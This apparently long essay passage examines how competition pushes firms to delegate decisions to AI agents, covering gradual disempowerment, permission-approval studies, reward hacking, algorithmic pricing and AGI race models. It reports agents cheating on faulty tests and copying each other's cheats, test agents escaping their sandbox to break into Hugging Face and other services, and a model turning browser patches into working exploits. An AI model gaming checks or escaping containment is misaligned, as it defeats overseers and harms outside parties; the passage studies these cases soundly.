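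The erosion of human decision-making is closer to the sum of many firms' choices. Each bank that stops having people review new accounts slightly reduces the number of people who understand the work, could notice a mistake or could take over from the agents. No single bank can cause or prevent the whole loss. If a bank with 30% of the country's accounts keeps its reviewers, it preserves perhaps 30% of that capacity, which may or may not be enough to run the system in an emergency. The difficulty of running millions of agents does slow this harm, because replacing human judgement across an economy takes many more agents than one attack does.

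A defensive invention is a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds and repairs a flaw in a web browser, the others need not find it again. But the repair protects only people who install it, so the benefit also depends on how many people do so and how quickly it reaches them. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, repairs that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the repairs to the flaws and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Publishing a repair can therefore help attackers until users receive it.

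### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also do harm when every member is careful and means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when any one member can take a step that affects everybody, and each judges separately whether it is worth taking.

Suppose that five developers each have a similar model and must judge whether publishing its weights would do more good than harm. Publishing would do more harm, but their estimates contain random errors, and each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does so is 58%, and with 20 developers it rises to 97%. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and is likely to be too optimistic. Since nobody can recall published weights, the other developers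 can't undo the mistake. If any member of a group can veto a step, the opposite problem arises, and the most pessimistic member blocks too many good projects.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which members of such a group should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can discount its own estimate, since being the only one in favour is a sign of having made a mistake. Experienced bidders at an auction similarly bid below their own valuations, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated most. Members can also defer to the majority, or to an institution with authority to decide, even if they remain unconvinced. If the five developers voted and followed the majority, the chance of publication would fall from 58% to 3%.

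Voting works this well only if the errors are independent. Developers that rely on the same misleading benchmark would tend to make the same mistake, and voting would not correct it. The remedies also assume that everyone wants the common good and broadly agrees on what it is. But developers disagree about whether open weights do more harm than good, and some earn money or influence by publishing them. A developer might therefore ignore the majority for reasons other than an error of judgement.

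### What one large firm can change

While only one firm has a dangerous ability, its care determines the outcome under all three of Hirshleifer's rules. The firm can keep the model private or restrict who uses it, and use the time to help repair the systems the model could attack. It stops being the only one when another developer catches up, possibly well before an open-weight model does.

After that, the firm's influence over weakest-link harms shrinks quickly. In the example with a 5% chance of recklessness, if one of five actors becomes perfectly careful, the group's risk falls from 23% to 19%. With 100 actors, the same change lowers the risk only from 99.41% to 99.38%. The firm's restraint still has some value, because its own carelessness could still cause a catastrophe, but its restraint alone cannot prevent one.

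A large firm has more influence over harms that add up. According to Stewart, six leading Chinese developers together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This suggests that if either American company changed its default settings, it would affect a large share of the work people give to agents. But revenue understates the use of cheap and free models, and a customer who dislikes the new settings can switch to one of those. A large firm can achieve the most by inventing defences, because a single success can help everyone, whatever its rivals do.

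## Why firms hand decisions to agents

The second premise is that firms that delegate more decisions to agents gain an advantage over firms that delegate less. If so, a bank that keeps people in charge of opening accounts will lose business to banks that do not. Otherwise, firms have their own reasons to keep people in control and lose little by doing so.

The idea that firms gain by handing decisions to AI predates today's agents. Some researchers once hoped to make advanced AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which would supply information and leave every action to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern replied that such tools would be less intelligent and less economically valuable than "agent AIs", which act on their own. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks compared the spread of such agents to natural selection. AI systems differ, companies keep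 and copy the successful ones, and competition may favour those that take over human roles.

Firms went on to build agents, although a deployer can still use one only as a tool. Neither argument explains in detail how a society could lose control because its firms handed over one task after another.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions and none tried to seize power.

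Firms start handing decisions to agents because agents cost less than staff. A compliance officer at our mid-sized bank needs a salary and years of training, and can read a limited number of files a day. The bank can add another agent for the price of the computing power and run it all night. A rival that lets its agents decide can open accounts within minutes. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Regulation adds to the cost difference, because employers must pay staff a minimum wage and make social security contributions, but face few such costs for agents.

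Investment in human skill falls when people expect agents to take over the work. If banks expect agents to do compliance, for example, they have less reason to train junior staff, and students have less reason to choose the career. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It can begin before agents are good enough to do the work, and it leaves fewer people who could take the work back.

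The last step concerns institutions such as governments and markets, which people control explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. People also have implicit control, because institutions cannot function without their labour. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers must keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, even if it would rather ignore them. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and most people have money to spend because they work.

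If agents did most of the work, people would lose much of their control over companies and governments. A strike would not stop a company run by agents, and a boycott by people with little money would hardly hurt it. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the voters would no longer risk losing its tax revenue or its army. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens.

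The comparison with oil states suggests only a tendency. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. So institutions that people build while they have leverage may survive after they lose it. But even an oil state needs people to staff its police and army, and AI could remove that dependence too.

Trying to repair one institution can also put more strain on another. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy food, but they would depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, the milder one, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking say in how society uses its resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many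 cannot meet basic needs.

These later steps are conjectures about a much more automated economy. The claim that human review weakens and firms drop it is easier to test, because both have begun to happen in programming.

### How well people review agents

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

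The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (937 of 1,053). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943. A firm that kept the classifier and dropped human approval would have lost almost no protection in this test.

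Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a change to it. The testers also had less to lose than a programmer whose own work is at risk. Anthropic did find a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

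Business customers that adopted the classifier also seemed to get more done, with its users submitting about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). This is direct but weak evidence for the second premise, because the most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt the classifier, and a count of changes doesn't measure their value.

Many users had already weakened manual review themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules exempting some commands from approval, and many of these rules let almost anything through. Gusto, an American payroll company, adopted the classifier because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. Without automatic review, the agents at such a firm might realistically run with no review at all.

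Users were more critical when they had a larger decision to make. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents erodes the abilities reviewers need. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Experienced programmers who oversee agents often trust an agent to follow its plan and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses, rotation of reviewers and regular practice of the underlying skills. Much of their evidence comes from self-reports, early studies and older kinds of automation,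 so it is uncertain how quickly reviewers lose skill.

The problem extends beyond programming. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Results vary with the reviewer's expertise and how the person and AI work together. But where the AI is the better of the two, a firm that removes the reviewer may gain accuracy as well as save a salary.

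### The price of attention

A bank could try paying its reviewers to stay alert, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Suppose that reading a file carefully costs a reviewer effort worth $1 and reveals any error in it. The bank cannot see how carefully she reads, so it pays her a bonus for each file that turns out to be correct. If the agent makes an error with probability *p*, she gets the bonus with probability 1 − *p* when she approves the file unread, and for certain when she reads it. Reading therefore raises her expected pay by *p* times the bonus, and is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least $1/*p*.

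| Share of files the agent gets wrong | Smallest bonus per correct file |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

Because nearly every file is correct, the bank would pay the bonus nearly every time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved a more general result. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More complicated schemes that reward only accuracy may slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

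Yin and colleagues also found that the bank can solve this problem by planting errors. If it puts a known error in 5% of files and pays a $20 bonus only for catching those, careful reading is worthwhile for the reviewer, however reliable the agent is. The average cost is $1 per file. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, and the bank must correct the planted ones before they affect customers.

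Even at that price, the bank may not want the review. If the agent errs in one file in 1,000, the bank pays about $1,000 to find each error. It gains only if the error would have cost it more than that, and it has no commercial reason to count losses that fall on other people.

Bastani and Cachon note that a firm might instead delay adopting AI, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff attentive. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) similarly used an economic model to show that a firm that needs its workers' effort is more likely to leave decisions to them and to invest less in the AI's reliability. Delegating more to agents is therefore not always profitable, but it becomes more attractive as agents improve and human effort adds less to the result.

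### Commercial reasons to keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect firms to keep control of AI for commercial reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. They accept that having people review every action usually leads to superficial checks or loses out to a less safe alternative, but they regard such review as only one, extreme kind of oversight.

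Our bank could audit its agent before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, restrict it to the data it needs and make its actions reversible. It could also install a "circuit breaker" that automatically stops the agent opening new accounts if suspected fraud passes a set level. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of such control, much as factory workers now supervise machines that replaced manual labour. On this view, a firm can stay in control without approving each action.

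Narayanan and Kapoor's main commercial example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety helped to cause these results. But Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, so market pressure was not the only cause. Waymo also carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so its success is evidence that careful delegation can beat careless delegation, not that firms gain by delegating less.

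Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a case in which market forces were arguably too weak. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, whose harms are harder to prove than those of a car, since people can usually trace a crash to the car. A bank's agents can cause both kinds of harm. The bank will notice money lost to fraud, but it may never learn that its agent turned away an honest company, and the gradual loss of experienced staff won't be recorded as an accident.

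Slow adoption would give firms and regulators time to respond. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. Programmers have since adopted it quickly. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than doubled since late 2025. Other fields were far behind in February 2026, judging by the title of The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

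Even programmers used less autonomy than was available. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of Anthropic's February study, reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, while a typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic concluded that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. This supports the view that habits and organisations change slowly, and it means that firms could delegate much more without waiting for better models.

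### Building review into large tasks

The researcher Eric Drexler argues that people can use very capable AI without handing a whole task to one agent. He calls this approach an "open agency". His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, develops it under the name "agency architectures".

Suppose the bank wants to open accounts faster. Several models propose competing plans, and others criticise the plans and explain the trade-offs. The bank's managers choose a plan. Specialised agents carry out separate parts of it, each with a fixed budget and limited permissions, while independent systems monitor the results so the managers can revise the plan. Drexler points out that people already organise large projects, such as building a factory, in roughly this way. He argues that merging all these roles into one opaque system would be costly and simplify little.

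If he is right, review is part of doing a large task well, and a firm gains no advantage by removing it. The design also makes better use of people's attention, because managers judge a few plans instead of thousands of actions. The Claude Code figures support this, since users were much more willing to reject a plan than a single action.

Drexler accepts that single agents may be efficient for narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as driving. Deciding whether to approve one new bank account may be such a task. The bank could then let agents decide nearly every case and still control its policy on new accounts, which might be all the control it needs.

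Drexler's design does not reserve any role for people, and Drexler notes that AI models could in principle fill every role. If a rival also lets AI choose its plans, and those plans are better or arrive sooner, our bank faces pressure to do the same. Approving plans could also become routine, especially for managers who rely on AI to explain what the plans would do. The design is good evidence that firms can keep control of large tasks, but whether they can do so and stay competitive depends on how much human judgement still improves the result.

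### Opposition to delegation

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises scenarios of gradual loss of control for leaving out how societies react. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only speeds up this loss, and people drift towards catastrophe with little opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible, because people interpret new technologies, form movements and come into conflict over them. Their reactions could stop the process in some countries, reverse it or redirect it.

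A belief can affect events even if it is false. If enough customers think a bank is failing and withdraw their money, the bank will fail. Similarly, customers who distrust banks run by agents might take their business elsewhere, even if the agents make fewer mistakes than people. The bank would then lose money by delegating, and the second premise would not hold in that market.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and act together, but argue that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. This is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to assume it will fail, since many governments eventually restricted smoking.

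Jedlička's criticism therefore weakens the claim that present trends will probably lead to disempowerment. It weakens the second premise less, because delegation can be profitable for each firm even while the public opposes it. Apart from customers' choices, most of the reactions Jedlička describes are forms of collective action. If they succeeded, society would have kept control through collective action rather than firms' separate decisions.

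### What would settle the question

Current evidence supports the second premise for routine approvals, where people add little and slow the work down. The premise is still unproven for larger decisions, such as which customers a bank should serve.

Both sides expect the use of agents to keep rising, so a further rise would not show which is right. They disagree about what will happen to human control as agents improve. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms will spend more on auditing and monitoring, and a growing share of workers will do this work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will play a shrinking part in important decisions, even where mistakes are costly. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Planting errors could also show whether the remaining reviewers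 notice them.

Directly testing the premise that firms do better when they hand decisions to agents would require comparing similar firms. A supplier that serves many banks could recruit 50 volunteer banks for a trial and randomly choose 25 to drop human sign-off on new accounts. After two years, it could compare the two groups' growth and profits, including losses from fraud and departing customers. If the banks without sign-off did better, the premise would hold for that decision in that industry.

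Such a trial could still miss rare disasters. If dropping sign-off caused a ruinous failure an average of once every 500 years at each bank, a two-year trial at 25 banks would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Without one, dropping sign-off would look safer than it was. Managers who watch their rivals for a few years can underestimate the risk for the same reason.

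## When each firm chooses sensibly and all are worse off

Delegating work to AI can be profitable for each firm and still leave all of them worse off, if most of the costs fall on others. In February 2026 the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Dismissed workers are also customers, mostly of other companies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models what happens when every firm replaces workers with AI and so reduces the spending that all the firms depend on.

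The model is about jobs and consumer demand, not human control, but we can follow its reasoning step by step and check which steps still hold when the shared loss is a loss of control.

### How much each firm automates

Ten equal firms sell the same product. Each has the same number of positions, and in each position one worker does one task. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks, α, to hand to AI.

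| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of firms | 10 |
| *w* | Wage per task | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of AI per task | 0.3 |
| *s* = *w* − *c* | Saving per automated task | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on the firms' product | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that dismissed workers replace, for example through new jobs | 0.3 |
| *ℓ* = λ(1 − η)*w* | Sales that the firms together lose per automated task | 0.35 |
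| *k* | How quickly tasks become harder to automate | 1 |

A firm automates its easiest tasks first. Converting the next task costs *k*α, so the total cost of conversion is *k*α²/2 per position. The firms share all sales equally, so each loses *ℓ* times the average automation rate of the ten, written ᾱ. Compared with a world in which nobody automates, a firm's profit per position changes by

*s*α − *k*α²/2 − *ℓ*ᾱ

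Suppose one firm considers automating slightly more. For each extra task it saves *s* and pays *k*α. It also loses sales, but only *ℓ*/*N*, because the other nine firms bear the rest of the loss. Automating more is worthwhile until *s* equals *k*α + *ℓ*/*N*, so the firm chooses

α = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

If all ten firms raised their rates together, each would lose the full *ℓ*. The rate that gives them the highest profits is therefore

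α = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

In the example, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks (0.7 − 0.035), although 35% would be best for all of them. The first formula does not include rivals' rates, so 66.5% is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. The table shows the change in one firm's profit per position for each combination of choices.

| | Nine rivals automate 35% | Nine rivals automate 66.5% |
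|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| Firm automates 66.5% | 0.111 | 0.012 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. A firm that cuts its rate to 35% alone loses about 0.05 per position, but if all ten make the cut together, each gains about that much. For a firm with 1,000 positions and a yearly wage of $50,000, that amount is about $2.5 million a year.

When one firm holds back, the average rate falls only from 66.5% to about 63%. Its nine rivals together gain 0.099, twice what the firm gives up, but the firm can't collect any of that gain. Workers as a group also lose, keeping about 53% of their original income at the rate the firms choose, compared with 76% at the rate that would be best for the firms.

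In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, this result occurs even though every firm can see exactly how layoffs reduce spending, so a warning would not change what any firm does.

Competition widens the gap. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and stop at 35%. Two firms would each automate 52.5%, so adding one competitor creates half of the largest possible gap. As more firms enter, the rate approaches 70% but never reaches it.

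Better AI widens the gap as well. If AI produces more than a worker does, a firm that automates more than its rivals also takes some of their customers. Once every firm has done the same, no firm has gained customers, but they have all automated further.

### Remedies in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tried several common proposals. These are the results of putting the example's numbers into their formulas:

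| Remedy | Firms automate | Best rate for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Five of the ten firms act together | 59.5% on average | 35% |
| Dismissed workers replace 80% of lost wages | 69% | 60% |
| Tax of 0.315 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income, paid to everyone whether they work or not, raises sales by a fixed amount. A firm gets its share of those sales however many tasks it automates, so its best choice stays the same. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it.

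Giving workers a share of profits returns some of the lost spending, but workers spend only half of their income on the firms' product. No firm would offer this share voluntarily, because it would pay the full cost and receive only a small part of the extra sales. If five firms acted together, they would each automate 52.5% and the other five would stay at 66.5%. The outsiders would gain more than the members, even though only the members had cut back on automation.

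Retraining also narrows the gap between the rate of automation firms choose and the best rate. Firms automate slightly more than before, but each automated task does less damage, so the best rate rises towards the rate they choose. If dismissed workers typically moved to better-paid jobs, firms would instead automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

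The tax works because a firm pays it on each task it automates. The rate is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.315, which equals the loss that each automated task imposes on the other nine firms. A firm already bears 0.035 of the loss itself, so with the tax it faces the full 0.35 and stops automating at 35% out of self-interest. If the government returned the revenue in equal lump sums, every firm would earn as much as under perfect cooperation.

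In a model with identical firms, a legal limit of 35% would close the gap just as well as a tax, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax can. Their result is better evidence for binding all firms, or for changing what each firm earns from the next task, than for a tax in particular.

### If the shared loss is human control

Suppose the ten firms are banks, and human control shrinks slightly with each file an agent decides without a human reviewer. Part of the argument still applies, because a bank that drops a reviewer keeps the whole saving and bears only some of the loss. It therefore drops too many reviewers, even if its managers understand the effect.

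In the layoff model, however, the rest of the loss falls on the other firms, so an agreement among all ten could reach the rate that is best for them. A loss of human control falls mainly on people outside the industry. Suppose that each automated task does 0.35 of harm, as before, but the ten banks together bear only a fifth of it. Each bank would then automate 69.3% of its tasks if it acted alone and 63% if all ten acted together, while the best rate for society would still be 35%. Even a perfect agreement among the banks would close less than a fifth of the gap between the rate they choose alone and the best rate for society.

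A tax would also be harder to set, because the ability to overrule an agent has no market price, whereas a government could estimate lost sales from figures for wages, spending and re-employment. The number of automated tasks is not a good measure of lost control either. A bank could dismiss a hundred clerks who never made a decision and lose little control, or keep all its staff but lose much more by no longer letting them reject the agent's proposals.

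The model also treats every automated task as equally harmful. But control might be lost suddenly, when too few people remain to run the banks in an emergency. One more dismissal would hardly matter until staffing neared that point. A single large bank could then prevent the loss by keeping its reviewers, so its restraint might achieve more than it does in the model.

### What the model leaves out

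Firms in the model choose only once, whereas real firms interact repeatedly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that fear of retaliation would sustain cooperation even then, because firms cannot see each other's automation rates and retaliation cannot undo an investment a rival has already made.

They describe their simplifications as conservative, meaning that the real problem is probably worse, but that is not clearly true of the assumption that all firms are equal. A firm with half of all sales would bear half of the loss it caused, and would automate only 52.5% of its tasks even if it had many small rivals. The gap should therefore be smaller in markets dominated by a few large firms, although such markets have other drawbacks.

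The model also omits reputation. Suppose customers pay more for service by people, so a firm loses 0.315 in revenue for every task it automates. This loss has the same effect as the tax, and the firm stops automating at 35% without any law or agreement. But 0.315 is 45% of what the firm saves by automating a task, so customers would have to care a great deal about being served by people. They would also have to know which tasks people still do. And customers reward a firm for what they value themselves, such as a patient reply to a complaint, and that may have little to do with how much the firm's choices harm everyone else.

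The extent of the spending effect outside the model is unknown. The basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' product, and the gap narrows if they do. Layoffs in other industries would add to the fall in sales, while new occupations would reduce it over time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing for the effect by looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology should normally raise profits. They acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough for this test, and describe their result as a structural vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

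### Automated prices at German petrol stations

Software that sets prices automatically, a simpler technology, provides better evidence that firms' automated decisions can harm others. It became widely available to German petrol stations around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that stations that adopted it increased their margins (the difference between retail and wholesale price), but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

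No public record shows which stations used the software, so the economists looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day and faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if it showed at least two of these sudden changes within four weeks. Well-managed stations might both adopt early and earn more for other reasons. To separate the software's effect from the effect of good management, the economists used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt.

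Estimates of the increase differ between versions of the work. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) put it at 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, where both stations in a two-station market adopted. In a summary of the research, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the economists, gave almost 40% for markets with two or three stations. Ershov gave 30% for the same kind of market in a later talk, according to MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024).

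The 2021 draft also describes how the increase may have come about. When both stations used the software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with its own. A price cut then wins few customers, so neither station has much reason to make one. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning that price cuts gain little. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence that any station or software company had broken the law, and firms that never communicate generally do not violate competition rules.

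Drivers bore these costs while the stations gained, so the stations, unlike the firms in the layoff model, would have had no reason to agree to stop. In a two-station market, either station could have protected drivers by not adopting, because margins did not change when only one of the two adopted. But that station would have had to forgo the higher margin.

One firm's pricing software can sometimes raise prices without help from a rival's software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites Brown and MacKay, who showed that prices rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology. Competitors can also buy their software from the same supplier. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) reports that electricity bids moved together more closely in regions where fewer companies provided the bidding software. Banks that rent their agents from the same few developers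 could likewise make similar decisions.

Such effects are not inevitable. In experiments reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Many did at first, and in one version of the experiment prices were initially higher than without the algorithm. But participants used it less as they gained experience, and prices fell in later rounds. The paper found only limited evidence that algorithms encourage collusion when people can decide whether to use them.

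### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also affect one another by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

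Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Its agents cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record that showed their colleagues' work and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents that saw a colleague's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Agents copied a cheat far more often when it was marked as accepted than when it was marked as rejected. They seem to have taken the record both as permission to cheat and as a working method for doing so.

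Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after cheating first spread, 30% of agents were cheating. The figure was 12% where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

However, these agents were teammates, not agents of rival firms. Cheating could spread between firms only if their agents read the same material, such as a public collection of code. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were of the same kind. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

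The choice of model also made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A developer may be able to keep its own model from cheating, whatever other agents do. But a deployer that tests an agent only in isolation could miss the problem, because the same OpenAI model behaved well alone and badly alongside other agents.

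### Who paid for the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and keep staff working around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for suspicious activity.

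A customer of the cloud company Modal Labs also suffered a break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated and found that its agents had breached four other services.

Even other developers' precautions made more work for the victim, Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

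OpenAI also used 3 million hours of computing on its investigation, which experts told Forlini was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and an OpenAI engineer said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. Forlini points out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed investors to trust it. The need to protect its reputation therefore led OpenAI to bear some of the cost it had caused. This is evidence against a strong form of the third premise, in which a firm bears almost none of the harm its agents do.

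But concern for its reputation restrains a firm only if people know whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face did not know when it disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's spending on its own investigation also did not compensate anyone else. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin 2026), Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing and the agents' full records, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July. In September a public interest law group sued, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

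In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He also warned against treating the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is a personal judgement, and Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI and was arguing for slower development across the industry. But if he is right about the possible scale of the damage, even a firm that accepted full responsibility might be unable to pay for it all. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so others would bear the rest of the cost.

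## How the spread of agents differs from the race to build AGI

Banks that hand account opening to agents are using AI that already exists. Much of the formal work on competition in AI is instead about a race between a few companies or states to build AGI first. In both cases, a careful actor can lose out to a careless one. But some remedies for the race would do nothing about the spread of agents, and at least one would speed it up.

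### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works properly equals the winner's *s*, whatever safety levels the other teams chose. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

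A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

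*s* = µ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. If the enmity between two teams (*e*) falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know more. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2, which makes skill more important relative to risk-taking:

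| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
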